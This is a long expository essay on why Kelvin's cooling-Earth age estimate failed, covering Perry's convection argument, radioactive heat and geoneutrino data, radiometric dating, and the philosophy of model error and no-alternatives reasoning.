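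### How solid rock can flow

Kelvin had good evidence that the Earth was solid, since the tides showed it to be as stiff as steel. For such an Earth to convect, rock has to hold its shape against a force that lasts a few hours but flow under one that lasts millions of years.

Kelvin liked to demonstrate a substance that behaved like this. American Scientist describes how he floated corks on water in a glass cylinder, covered them with a layer of Scottish shoemaker's wax and put bullets on top. Nothing seemed to happen at first, but after six months the corks had risen into the wax and the bullets had sunk into it. After a year the corks were on top and the bullets were at the bottom. He used the wax to illustrate the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. The ether had to be springy enough to transmit very fast vibrations, yet soft enough for the Earth to move through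 it.

Perry had this in mind when he wrote that Kelvin's calculation assumed that a solid Earth could not change shape even in 1,000 million years. He pointed out that passages in mines slowly close up and that layers of rock wrinkle and break. He knew that rock was "not like cobbler's wax", but wrote that a thousand million years "is a long time, and the forces are great".

A material that is both springy and viscous springs back from brief forces, but flows under forces that last longer than roughly its viscosity divided by its stiffness. Modern estimates of these for the mantle are about $10^{21}$ pascal-seconds and $10^{11}$ pascals, which gives a time of $10^{10}$ seconds, or about 300 years. A tidal pull that reverses every six hours is much too brief to make the rock flow, but the mantle has had millions of times longer than 300 years to do so.

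Hot rock deep in the mantle expands, becomes less dense than the rock around it and rises, while cold rock near the surface sinks, both at a few centimetres a year. At 5 centimetres a year, rock crosses the 2,900 kilometres of the mantle in about 60 million years. Conduction time grows with the square of distance, so heat would need about 230 billion years to cross the mantle by conduction. Even very slow flow can therefore bring up heat from depths that conduction could not draw on within the Earth's lifetime.

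Many of Kelvin's contemporaries already believed that rock could yield slowly. Geologists explained the height of mountains by supposing that the crust floats on denser material as icebergs float on water, so the material underneath had to give way. In a history of geology, Zittel (1901) reported that George Darwin thought the Earth was rigid but probably "viscous-elastic", and that Kelvin held much the same view. Nearly everyone considered what this meant for the Earth's shape but not for its heat.

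In *Physics of the Earth's Crust* (1881), Osmond Fisher argued for a plastic layer under a thin crust and pointed out that convection currents in it would invalidate Kelvin's limit. Perry was therefore not the first to raise convection, but he showed the effect of faster heat transport at depth with a simple calculation that Kelvin could not easily dismiss.

Crediting Perry with discovering convection in the solid mantle is also a little generous. His remark about wax comes close, and American Scientist reads it as a proposal that the mantle is rigid in the short term and fluid in the long term. But the convection he discussed in his April reply took place in large masses of liquid, which he thought had probably solidified by now. He used the slow yielding of solid rock mainly against Kelvin's argument from the Earth's shape and spin. His calculation did not depend on whether the convecting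 material was liquid or solid, because it required only that something carry heat quickly at depth.

### Modern recalculations

Frank Richter returned to Kelvin's problem in the *Journal of Geology* in 1986. England, Molnar and Richter (2007) took it up again in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, published in *GSA Today*. They adapted the paper for general readers in *American Scientist*. They confirmed that convection, not radioactive heat, overturns Kelvin's conclusion. Full calculations of mantle convection, which were impossible before computers, support Perry's reasoning. Hofmeister and Criss (2007) published a one-page comment on the paper in *GSA Today* that July.

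Stevenson agrees that Kelvin's main error was neglecting convection. He adds that an Earth with no radioactive heat would very likely still convect, because the heat left over from its formation would be enough to keep the mantle moving.

Kelvin's formula also describes how the ocean floor cools. The Earth's outer layer is broken into plates, and where two of them move apart under the sea, hot rock rises along a ridge and becomes new ocean floor. This rock moves away from the ridge and cools from the top, like Kelvin's block of hot rock with a suddenly chilled surface. As it cools it shrinks, and the sea floor sinks. With ordinary modern values for mantle rock, the formula implies that the floor drops by about 350 metres times the square root of its age in millions of years. Floor that is 25 million years old should lie about 1,750 metres below the ridge, and floor that is 64 million years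 old about 2,800 metres below it. The prediction fits most of the ocean floor well.

Near the ridges, the measured gradients are smaller than the formula predicts because seawater circulates through cracks in the young rock and carries heat away. Geophysicists use the difference to work out how much water passes through. The formula also fails for sea floor older than about 80 or 90 million years. This second failure is evidence of another scale of convection underneath and helps geophysicists determine how thick the plates are. In both places, a calculation based on conduction fails because moving material also carries heat, as happened with Kelvin's calculation for the whole Earth.

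Stevenson points out that Kelvin's tens of millions of years are roughly the typical age of the ocean floor. They are a fair estimate of how long conduction takes to carry heat through the cool layer at the top of a convecting mantle. The mantle has overturned many times since the Earth formed, so that time doesn't measure the planet's total age. Kelvin's thermometers were in continental rock, most of it far older than any ocean floor, so the match is only rough. But it helps explain why he got tens of millions of years from good measurements.

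### Why Perry had so little effect

Perry's argument in *Nature*, which was as prominent then as it is now, attracted attention. The *Geological Magazine* reviewed his first article under the article's own title, *On the Age of the Earth*. Geikie saw "every prospect" that the physicists would now concede even more than 100 million years, and the newspaper article *Geological Time* reported his comments in New Zealand. Sollas said he would gladly give up a few million years for a theory that allowed fluid layers inside the Earth. Poulton consulted Perry and explained Perry's reasoning quite well to the British Association.

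Most of these people wanted the conclusion that Kelvin's limit was unsafe but did little with the mechanism. American Scientist adds that biologists freely admitted they could not follow the argument, and that geologists thought Perry's success showed their intuition was better than simple physics. It goes too far in suggesting that everyone missed the point about a flowing interior, because Fisher understood it well and said that convection currents would have the same effect as Perry's higher conductivity.

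Perry's manner cannot have helped his case, since he revered Kelvin and returned to his many other interests after the exchange instead of pressing the argument. He had also proposed a range of possible interiors without saying which he believed in. This was logically all he needed, but it let Kelvin choose which one to attack. The effect is plain in *On the Age of the World as depending on the Condition of the Interior*, an 1895 article in the *Geological Magazine*. It opens by saying that Kelvin's new figures made it "almost certain" that no evidence supported Perry's hypothesis about conductivity, and that geologists would now have even less time than before. In his 1897 address, Kelvin ignored Perry's argument.

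Stacey (2000), in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited*, gives a different explanation. He thinks the assumptions behind the cooling calculation were so insecure that it would have carried little weight if it had not agreed with the estimated age of the Sun. The Sun's apparently limited energy supply discouraged anyone from seriously rethinking the Earth. Refuting the calculation therefore left the problem of the Sun's age unsolved until physicists recognised fusion in the 1930s. Stacey sees only one possible earlier solution, a Sun with elements such as silicon and iron heavily concentrated at its centre, but he considers it implausible because the Sun's gas was presumably convecting.

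Kelvin's letter to Perry strongly supports Stacey. Kelvin conceded a factor of ten on the Earth's heat and hardly seemed to mind, because he still had a limit based on the Sun's heat. Perry saw the problem too and spent much of his April reply on it. He suggested that meteors from outside the solar system might have brought in far more energy than matter that fell together under gravity. He also anticipated Chamberlin's points about a dimmer young Sun and a warmer atmosphere. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb had objected that the Earth's water would freeze if the Sun's heat fell by even a quarter. Perry pointed to Mars, which gets only 40 percent as much sunlight as the Earth but has polar caps that melt in summer, although he admitted that the caps might be frozen carbon dioxide. Perry's doubts about the limit were reasonable, but he had not found a new source of energy, and he did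 not persuade Kelvin.

Still, the Sun cannot be the whole explanation. By about 1930, according to Burchfield, scientists had adopted the much longer timescale from radioactive dating, and this was before Bethe worked out how the Sun burns hydrogen. Good evidence about the Earth was therefore enough to overcome the argument from the Sun. Perry lacked such evidence and had shown only that the Earth could be older than Kelvin thought.

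The American Scientist article suggests that scientists might have accepted continental drift, the idea that continents move sideways over the Earth's surface, decades earlier if they had accepted Perry's argument. Most geologists rejected drift for much of the early twentieth century, and one main reason was their belief that the solid Earth could not flow. With Perry's argument in mind, the article suggests, they would have seen the first radioactive ages as confirmation of convection, and it would have been hard to keep arguing that continents were fixed.

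This is possible, and it would certainly have removed a bad objection. But a convecting interior does not have to move continents. In Perry's model the surface layer stays where it is. Planetary scientists now call this a "stagnant lid", which Plesa, Maia and colleagues (2024), in a review of the rocky planets, define as an immobile surface layer that heat crosses only by conduction. They describe the Earth's moving plates as unique among the rocky planets. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that convection in the mantle could carry continents along, but most geologists were not persuaded until the 1960s, when surveys of the ocean floor gave them direct evidence of the movement.

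## Laboratory measurement: radioactivity as a source of heat and as a clock

Radioactive atoms decay at a fixed rate and give off heat. The heat became the popular explanation of Kelvin's mistake about the Earth's age, but the fixed rate mattered much more because it let scientists date rocks and find out how wrong he had been.

### Radium and the Earth's heat

In March 1903 Pierre Curie and his assistant Albert Laborde announced that radium salts give off heat all the time. A gram of radium releases about 100 calories an hour, enough to melt more than its own weight of ice. By October Ernest Rutherford and Howard Barnes, at McGill University in Montreal, had found that the heat is proportional to the number of alpha particles the material emits. (These later turned out to be the nuclei of helium atoms.)

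That same month Joly suggested that radioactivity might supply some of the heat that escapes through the Earth's crust. Early in 1904 two German schoolteachers, Julius Elster and Hans Geitel, found a surprising amount of radium in ordinary garden soil. Rutherford calculated that if the whole Earth contained radium in the same proportion, the radium alone would more than replace the heat the planet loses.

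Rutherford lectured on this at the Royal Institution in London that spring. He later recalled noticing Kelvin in the half-dark room and being relieved to see him fall asleep. But when Rutherford reached the age of the Earth, "the old bird" sat up and gave him "a baleful glance". Rutherford suddenly thought to say that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat. When he added that this "prophetic utterance" referred to radium, Kelvin beamed at him.

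The only source for this story is Rutherford, who often repeated it, according to his biographer Arthur Eve. The story is also rather generous to Kelvin, whose reservation about unknown sources of heat concerned the Sun's future, not the Earth. An article in American Scientist suggests that the story's appeal may have helped spread the belief that radioactive heat had refuted Kelvin.

The physicist Robert Strutt, Lord Rayleigh's son, then measured the radium in igneous rocks. He found 50 to 60 times the average concentration that would keep the Earth's temperature steady. Since the Earth was presumably not heating up that fast, he concluded in 1906 that all its radioactive material must lie in a crust about 45 miles deep. Burchfield writes that Strutt found this incredible but saw no alternative. The Spectator (1909) reported an address that year in which J. J. Thomson (no relation of Kelvin)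 said the Earth gained more heat from radium than it was apparently losing.

Radium fascinated Kelvin, who discussed it at length with Rutherford and the Curies, but he did not believe that its atoms contained so much energy. Shortly after Rutherford's lecture, he suggested in print that waves in the ether might be feeding energy into the radium from outside. Curie had tentatively suggested much the same thing. Eve reported that Kelvin publicly gave up the idea later in 1904, and J. J. Thomson recalled him conceding in conversation that radium had made some of his assumptions untenable. Kelvin never published a retraction. In 1906 he argued in letters to the *Times* that radium could not account for the heat of the Earth or the Sun, and that only gravitation could. In one of his last papers, in 1907, he pictured radium atoms as firing off electrons with a sort of spring, which the ether then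 rewound.

Kelvin badly misunderstood the physics of radium, but he was right that radium does not power the Sun. He was also closer to the truth about the Earth than his younger opponents realised.

### Putting the heat into Kelvin's model

Radioactive heat can explain Kelvin's error only if adding it to his calculation gives a very different age. Radioactivity in the Earth produces about 20 terawatts, according to American Scientist, which is roughly half the heat now flowing out of the planet. But the sources of this heat lie throughout the mantle, and in 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres, a volume equal to about 5 percent of the mantle's.

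If the sources were evenly spread, only about 1 terawatt of the 20 would therefore reach the surface. This would account for some 2.5 percent of the measured gradient and leave cooling to explain the rest. The age varies inversely with the square of the gradient, so

$$t \approx \frac{98}{0.975^2} \approx 103\ \text{million years}$$

instead of Kelvin's 98 million. The other 19 terawatts would stay where they were produced and warm the deep rock by about a dozen degrees over that time.

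The heat sources are not evenly spread, however. Uranium, thorium and potassium, which produce nearly all the heat, are much more concentrated in the continental crust, where conduction can easily carry their heat to the surface. *Neutrino Geoscience* (2022) puts the continents' share at about 7 terawatts. *American Scientist* reports that a careful calculation with a realistic distribution still gives almost the same result as Kelvin's, and that ages above 100 million years remain incompatible with the measured temperature gradients.

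That limit may be a little strict for the continents, where Kelvin's temperature gradients were measured. Seven terawatts is about half the heat that escapes through the continents and their submerged edges. Cooling would then account for only half of the gradient, which would make the calculated age four times as great. Kelvin's 98 million years would become about 390 million, and his final range of 20 to 40 million would become 80 to 160 million. Radioactivity could therefore have brought Kelvin and the geologists of the 1890s into rough agreement, but the age they agreed on would still have been less than a tenth of the true one.

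The popular story was a more reasonable conclusion in 1906 than it is now. If a thin crust produced all the heat the Earth loses, as Strutt's measurements seemed to imply, it could keep the gradient steep for billions of years without heat from the interior, and the gradient would not show how long the Earth had been cooling. Rutherford's objection would then have been decisive, but we now know that the crust supplies only about a sixth of the heat.

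Bellini, Ianni and colleagues (2014), in *Geo-neutrinos*, likewise give radioactive heat only a "minor role" in Kelvin's error. Radioactive heat plays a much larger role in the real Earth, because convection carries it up from the mantle to where it can escape.

### Measuring the radioactive share

Measuring the heat that flows through the Earth's surface does not show how much of it comes from radioactive decay, because heat left over from the Earth's formation escapes in the same way. No one can collect rock from the deep mantle either, since the deepest borehole reaches only about 12 kilometres. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *Prediction of the Geoneutrino Signal at the Jinping Neutrino Experiment*, describe three groups of models of the Earth's composition, which imply that radioactive decay supplies about 11, 20 or 33 terawatts of the total heat flow of 46 terawatts.

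Physicists can test the models by counting antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos. Uranium and thorium emit antineutrinos in a fixed proportion to the heat they produce, and nearly all of these particles pass straight out of the Earth. Quanta Magazine's *Neutrinos From Deep Inside Earth Provide a New Picture of the Mantle* (2026) describes one detector, SNO+, in a Canadian mine 2 kilometres underground. Its acrylic sphere holds 780 tons of oily liquid that flashes when an energetic particle passes through, and nearly 10,000 light sensors record the flashes.

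Very rarely, an antineutrino hits a hydrogen nucleus in such a liquid and produces a positron and a neutron. The positron causes a flash at once. About 200 millionths of a second later, another nucleus captures the neutron and causes a second flash. Physicists look for this pair of flashes. Antineutrinos from potassium have too little energy to cause the reaction, so physicists have to rely on chemical estimates of potassium's share of the heat.

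The first two detectors to pick up these particles gave totals of 15.3 terawatts (KamLAND in Japan) and 38.2 terawatts (Borexino in Italy), both with wide margins of error. Leyton and Dye (2026), in *Resolving Radiogenic Heterogeneity in the Earth's Mantle with Multi-Site Geo-neutrino Measurements*, combined results from four detectors. They estimated 18.5 terawatts from the mantle, give or take 5.6, and 7.9 from the crust and the rigid rock just beneath it. The total of about 26, give or take 6, is a little over half of the 47 terawatts they use for the Earth's heat loss.

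Their estimate assumes that the mantle is well mixed, which the data do not entirely support. After Leyton and Dye subtracted the expected signal from nearby rock, the remainder attributed to the mantle was about four times as large at the Jiangmen detector in China as at the Kamioka detector in Japan, only 2,900 kilometres away. They think the cause is local or chance. The uncertainty hardly affects the verdict on Kelvin, because most of the disputed heat is too deep for conduction to reach. Even 33 terawatts, spread evenly, would raise his estimate only from 98 million years to about 105 million.

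### How decay dates a rock

A radioactive element loses the same fraction of its atoms in every year. If a crystal starts with $N_0$ atoms, the number left after time $t$ is

$$N = N_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where the decay constant $\lambda$ is 0.693 divided by the half-life, the time in which half the atoms decay. Uranium-238 turns into lead-206 through a chain of much shorter-lived elements. (The numbers distinguish isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights.) The number of lead atoms, $D$, is therefore the number of uranium atoms that have gone:

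$$D = N_0 - N = N\,(e^{\lambda t} - 1) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

Bellini, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Geoneutrinos and geoscience*, give the half-life of uranium-238 as 4.468 billion years, so $\lambda$ is $1.551\times10^{-10}$ per year. Suppose that a crystal now contains one atom of lead-206 for every four of uranium-238. Then

$$t = \frac{\ln 1.25}{1.551\times10^{-10}} \approx 1.44\ \text{billion years}$$

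This is the age of the crystal if it contained no lead-206 when it formed and has not gained or lost uranium or lead since. Crystals often fail to meet one of these conditions, and much of the later work on the method went into detecting when this had happened. But the calculation does not depend on how hot the Earth was, how well rock conducts heat or whether the mantle moves.

### Helium, lead and the first long ages

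Rutherford suggested in 1904 that the helium trapped in a radioactive mineral might reveal its age, and by 1906 he had dated a few ores at 400 million years or more. Strutt did most of the work on this method between 1908 and 1910. He began with fossil bones and phosphate nodules, which contain plenty of radium and come from beds whose order geologists already knew. The nodules lost helium in his laboratory faster than the radium produced it, so the ages he calculated could only be minimums. One nodule from the Carboniferous, the period of the great coal beds, had a minimum age of 141 million years.

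Harder minerals held the gas better. Strutt got 321 million years for zircon crystals from the early Palaeozoic, the era that begins with the Cambrian, and more than 700 million for crystals from some of the oldest known rocks.

Bertram Boltwood, a chemist at Yale, came to the lead method almost by accident. He had noticed that uranium ores always contain lead, and he wanted to prove that uranium finally turns into lead. If it does, geologically older minerals should contain more lead for the same amount of uranium. Burchfield reports that Boltwood found a consistently good match in 43 minerals. Boltwood also calculated their ages, which he published in 1907 and which ranged from 410 million to 2.2 billion years. These ages were rough because nobody had yet measured uranium's decay rate properly, and because Boltwood ignored lead from thorium, not believing that thorium produced any.

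He then moved on to other questions, as Rutherford had. Arthur Holmes, one of Strutt's students, revived the lead method in 1911 and worked on it almost alone for years. By 1917 other researchers had shown that uranium and thorium turn into different isotopes of lead, which cleared up much of the confusion.

### The geologists' objections

Radioactive heat had pleased many geologists because it seemed to free them from Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age. Reade was delighted to be rid of "the bugbear of a narrow physical limit". Radioactive ages were less welcome because they were far longer than the 100 million years geologists had settled on, and most geologists ignored them.

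Joly and the American geologist George Becker attacked the radioactive ages, and some of their objections were good. The lead ages disagreed with the helium ages, and the chemistry of decay was still unsettled, whereas the estimates from sediment and salt seemed to agree. Becker revised Kelvin's cooling calculation, got 60 million years, and thought further research was unlikely to change this by more than 5 million. He argued that geologists should accept a radioactive method only if it gave ages of the same order as their own. But he admitted that a wish to agree with Kelvin had probably influenced the earlier geological estimates.

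Frank Clarke, chief chemist of the United States Geological Survey, repeated Joly's salt calculation in 1910 with measurements from dozens of rivers around the world. His basic figure was 80,726,000 years, almost exactly what Joly had found, but his method had the same flaw.

Joly's best argument was that an unsuspected phenomenon had upset Kelvin's calculation, so another might upset the physicists' next one. He suggested that uranium had decayed faster in the distant past, and looked for evidence in pleochroic halos, microscopic dark spheres that alpha particles make around specks of uranium or thorium in some minerals. Several halos seemed to need more alpha particles than decay at a constant rate could have produced in the time that geologists allowed. Joly took this as a sign of faster decay and does not seem to have considered that the minerals might be older. In 1913 he and Rutherford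 used halos to date some minerals, and their most reliable ages were even higher than those from helium and lead.

Holmes replied in the same year that both sides assumed a constant rate. Experiments had repeatedly shown that short-lived radioactive elements decay steadily, and he saw no reason for long-lived ones to differ. But nobody could show that rivers had always carried the same load, and they were probably carrying more than usual because today's continents are unusually large and high. This answered Joly much better than telling him to trust the physicists would have. Joly was right to ask whether something was missing, but his own method was much more open to that doubt.

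Joseph Barrell, professor of geology at Yale, did the most to persuade geologists to accept radioactive dating. He warned in 1917 that the method might also conceal "factors undetected and unsuspected". But after reviewing a huge amount of geological evidence, he concluded that land is now eroding perhaps 10 or 15 times faster than its long-term average. The old estimates from sediment and salt could therefore be lengthened to match the radioactive ages. This did not address the main fault in Joly's salt method, which was the lost sodium, but it allowed geologists to accept the new dates without giving up their observations.

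The Sun was still a difficulty. In a 1915 article printed in Scientific American, the physicist F. A. Lindemann defended Kelvin but agreed that radioactivity had "invalidated completely" the argument from underground heat. Fusion was not yet known, and Lindemann calculated that contraction could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for only 18.3 million years. He noted that a Sun made entirely of uranium would gain only another 5 million.

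Most scientists decided not to wait for an explanation of the Sun. At a joint discussion at the British Association in 1921, speakers generally accepted an age of around 1.5 billion years, and only Sollas still sided with Joly, who never publicly gave in. In 1931 a committee of the US National Research Council largely ended the dispute. Holmes wrote the longest part of its report and concluded that the Earth was more than 1.46 billion years old and probably much less than 3 billion. Only seven samples met the committee's standards for a reliable date, but the geologist Charles Schuchert, initially sceptical, announced that he had "wholly gone over into the camp of the radioactive workers".

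### Patterson's meteorites

Dating the oldest rocks gives only a minimum age for the Earth, because the planet has melted, buried or worn away its original surface. Clair Patterson instead dated meteorites, which formed at about the same time as the planets and have changed much less since.

His method used two clocks at once. Uranium-235 decays to lead-207 about six times faster than uranium-238 decays to lead-206, while no radioactive decay produces lead-204. Suppose that two meteorites formed together with the same mixture of lead but different amounts of uranium. If $\Delta$ means the difference between them today, then

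$$\frac{\Delta\,(^{207}\text{Pb}/^{204}\text{Pb})}{\Delta\,(^{206}\text{Pb}/^{204}\text{Pb})} = \frac{1}{138}\cdot\frac{e^{\lambda_{235}t}-1}{e^{\lambda_{238}t}-1}$$

where 138 is the present ratio of uranium-238 to uranium-235. The amount of uranium in each meteorite cancels out. On a graph of the two lead ratios, all meteorites of the same age should therefore lie on one straight line, and its slope gives the age. With modern decay rates, a slope of about 0.62 corresponds to 4.55 billion years.

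Patterson found in 1956 that three stony and two iron meteorites lay on such a line, and calculated an age of 4.55 billion years, give or take 70 million. Lead from Pacific seafloor sediment, which he used as a rough average for the Earth, fell on the same line. The current figure for the Earth's age, 4.54 billion years, is well within his margin of error. The oldest solid grains in meteorites are slightly older, at 4.568 billion years.

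## Historical and philosophical analysis: what kind of mistake it was

Patterson's 1956 measurement left no doubt that Kelvin was wrong about the Earth's age. Writers still disagree about what kind of mistake he made, and therefore about which other arguments his case should lead us to distrust.

### New physics or a neglected process

Many writers treat Kelvin as a careful reasoner proved wrong by a discovery no one could have foreseen. One is Yudkowsky (2018), whose essay *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* is about judging each step of an argument on its merits, whatever one thinks of the conclusion. The essay uses Kelvin as a rare example of a good argument for a false conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that Kelvin's separate lines of reasoning "all failed simultaneously in a surprising way" because nobody yet knew about nuclear reactions, and added that most of the time this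 does not happen.

A reader replied with a passage from American Scientist about Perry, and correctly pointed out that Kelvin's biggest mistake about the Earth was leaving out convection. The reader was puzzled that convection could allow an older Earth, since it must also make the Earth cool faster. It does, so a convecting Earth has less heat left at any given age than Kelvin's. But thermometers near the surface measure how fast heat is escaping, and convection keeps it escaping fast for billions of years.

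*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) says an argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because the model built from the theory leaves something out, or because somebody has miscalculated. The dispute over the Earth's age has examples of all three. The physics of 1862 did not include nuclear fusion, so Kelvin's limit for the Sun was a failure of theory. He understood both conduction and convection but allowed only conduction in the solid Earth, so his limit for the Earth was a failure of the model. King miscalculated a cooling time as 15 million years when it should have been 25 million.

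Ord and colleagues classify Kelvin's age of the Earth as a failure of theory because they attribute his error to radioactivity. But the error more closely resembles their example of a failed model, the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. The American physicists who ran the test understood the relevant theory, but their model of the explosion neglected lithium-7's contribution, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

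Nobody checking Kelvin's work in 1862 could have discovered fusion, but someone could have thought of convection, as Fisher had by 1881. Kelvin's mistake about the Earth therefore became less excusable over time. In 1862 he had good evidence that the Earth was rigid, and it was reasonable to assume that a rigid body only conducts heat. By 1897 he had conceded to Perry that underground heat alone might allow an age of 4,000 million years, yet he still published a range of 20 to 40 million without mentioning the objection. The Sun's age gave him another reason to trust his limit, but it did not justify leaving out Perry's objection.

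### Religion and authority

The historian Leonard Wilson traces the mistake to Kelvin's religion. Wilson (2007) argued at a meeting of the Geological Society of America that Kelvin's physics assumed a created universe, which energy had entered at the Creation and in which it had been dissipating ever since. Kelvin found support in the Bible for the idea that the ageing world would perish and give way to a new heaven and a new earth. In Wilson's account, natural selection challenged this view, so Kelvin attacked the unlimited time on which Darwin relied. Wilson (2011), in *Religious assumptions in Lord Kelvin's estimates of the Earth's age*, called the destruction of Darwin's theory Kelvin's "primary aim".

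Wilson also accuses Kelvin of a contradiction. Kelvin's Earth began as a hot liquid, but the mathematics he took from Fourier describes heat moving through a solid. By assuming a rigid interior, Kelvin left the Earth's store of deep heat out of the calculation, and Wilson points out that including it would have given much higher ages.

Wilson is right about the deep heat, and there is some evidence for the motive. Kelvin was pleased in 1869 to think that his limit disproved natural selection, and he gave his 1897 address to the Victoria Institute, which Wilson describes as an organisation devoted to defending religion against science. But Kelvin was working on the Earth's age in the 1840s, and Burchfield dates his conviction that uniformitarianism was wrong to the mid-1850s, several years before the *Origin of Species*. In 1862 Kelvin also assumed a starting temperature higher than the melting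 point he thought more likely, which gave Darwin about ten times as long as that melting point would have.

Kelvin also took the change from liquid to solid into account. He argued from experiments that crust would sink until the globe was solid nearly all through, and he started his calculation only from that point. Wilson dismisses the 1897 version of this account as fantastic, but Barus's measurements supported its main premise. The strongest evidence against Wilson is probably that Huxley, who had good reason to look for a religious assumption in Kelvin's physics, could not find any bad assumption about the Earth's interior. Burchfield thinks religion played a "relatively insignificant" part in these later controversies. It may have made an Earth of finite age more welcome to Kelvin, but people who did not share his beliefs accepted the same premises.

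Kelvin's authority explains more, though mostly why the mistake lasted. Croll had questioned his account of the Sun's heat and Fisher his assumption of a solid interior, so Wilson overstates the case when he says that Kelvin's fame kept anyone from examining his assumptions until Perry did so in 1894. But very few people were in a position to object. Burchfield found that only a small group, nearly all British, worked on geological time in the second half of the nineteenth century. Physicists on the Continent seem to have ignored the problem, and most geologists did not notice Kelvin's arguments for the first few years, because he had put them in the language of physics. American geologists took their figures from British colleagues, so when textbooks in both countries gave 100 million years, they were mostly repeating Kelvin's calculation.

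Burchfield thinks Kelvin made a reasonable attack on a doctrine that needed to be challenged, and that geology was better for it. He sees Kelvin's influence in fields as far from heat flow as palaeontology and the study of mountain-building. Geologists kept their belief in uniform natural laws but became readier to measure things and to borrow from other sciences. Burchfield also lists bad effects, including some misleading speculation about time and a generation of geologists who were too harsh on Lyell. This assessment seems right, but it concerns the argument's effects, and an argument with a false premise can still benefit a science.

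### The chance that an argument is unsound

Kelvin's range was a statement about the Earth's age if his model was right. Ord and colleagues give a formula that also takes in the chance that a model is wrong. They devised it for catastrophes that scientists judge to be very unlikely, such as large asteroid impacts. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Let $X$ be the event that an argument makes out to be unlikely, and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. Then

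$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A scientific report on a risk supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of the event given that the argument is sound.

Take $X$ to be that the Earth has been solid for more than 400 million years. Suppose Kelvin's model gave this a chance of 1 in 1,000, and that a reader in 1862 thought there was a 10 percent chance of a serious fault in the model. Suppose also that if the model was faulty, the reader would have thought such an age as likely as not. Then

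$$P(X) = 0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.05 \approx 0.051$$

or about 1 in 20, which is fifty times the figure from the model. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a fault. If better measurements had cut the model's own figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the total would have gone from 5.1 percent to 5.0 percent. King and Barus were improving the part of the sum that hardly mattered.

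The result depends heavily on what the reader expects if the model is faulty:

| Chance of the greater age if the model is faulty | Total chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.19 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.1 percent |

In the top row, the possible fault makes no difference. The total is large only if there is some reason to think a faulty model would be wrong in that particular direction. Geologists had such a reason, since the thickness of the rocks and the long history of life both pointed to an older Earth. Even the bottom row leaves Kelvin very probably right, so it would have justified looking for the fault but not announcing that the Earth was billions of years old.

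To gauge how often careful arguments contain serious faults, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound. They also discuss a safety analysis for an accelerator on Long Island that needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole analysis would have a 0.3 percent chance, far more than the danger it was meant to measure. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two other researchers noticed a real gap. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it.

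A second, independent argument reduces the risk of error. If two arguments for the same limit each have a 10 percent chance of a fatal fault, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. Kelvin had two such arguments, one from the Earth and one from the Sun, and both failed for largely unrelated reasons. He may have been unlucky, but 10 percent was probably too low for the Sun argument, since he had himself proposed and abandoned one theory of the Sun's heat between 1854 and 1861.

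### Having no alternative

Kelvin's case for each of his theories of the Sun's heat was that he could think of no other. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask when such reasoning is justified. They consider a theory that scientists cannot yet test directly, such as string theory in physics, and ask whether it becomes more credible when scientists have looked hard for a rival that fits the same facts and have not found one.

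Dawid and colleagues prove that failing to find an alternative to a theory supports it, at least slightly. If $T$ means that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and $F$ means that nobody has found an alternative, then $P(T \mid F) > P(T)$. The proof relies on the fact that we don't know how many alternatives exist. If there are few, scientists are more likely to have failed to find one and to have hit on the right theory already. The proof needs several assumptions, most of them mild. One is that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is, but Herzberg (2014) showed in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* that the result holds without it. Another is that we are not already certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

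But scientists may also find no alternative because the problem is too hard for them. As an invented example, suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several, and finding one is equally likely to be easy or hard. If alternatives exist, scientists have a 90 percent chance of finding one when it is easy and 10 percent when it is hard. The theory has a 90 percent chance of being right if it has no alternatives and 30 percent if it has several. A failed search then raises the theory's chance of being right from 60 to 70 percent, and the chance that the problem is hard from 50 to 63 percent. The failure is therefore slightly stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that the theory is right.

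Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at the record of similar theories in the same field. If theories that once had no known rivals have usually gone on to pass their tests, alternatives in that field are probably scarce. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, criticised the no-alternatives argument, and Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the starting beliefs it needs are plausible in a successful research field. Research on the Sun's heat was not such a field in 1862, because the chemical and meteoric theories had both failed. Kelvin had also defended the meteoric theory on the grounds that there was no alternative. By the standard of Dawid and colleagues, his second such appeal should have carried very little weight.

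In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford made a broader case about what he called unconceived alternatives. Scientists can establish a theory by eliminating its rivals only if they have considered every serious candidate. Stanford argued from the history of science that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories as well as the ones they held. He concluded that we should expect today's scientists to be missing alternatives to their fundamental theories too.

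Fusion is an excellent example of an unconceived alternative, because nobody in 1862 had the concepts needed to propose it. Convection was a neglected alternative, since Fisher and Perry both thought of it and Kelvin himself used it for the molten Earth. Someone proposing a limit can do little about unconceived alternatives except leave room for them, but may find neglected ones by rechecking whether the evidence rules out the causes they excluded.

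### More data and a wrong model

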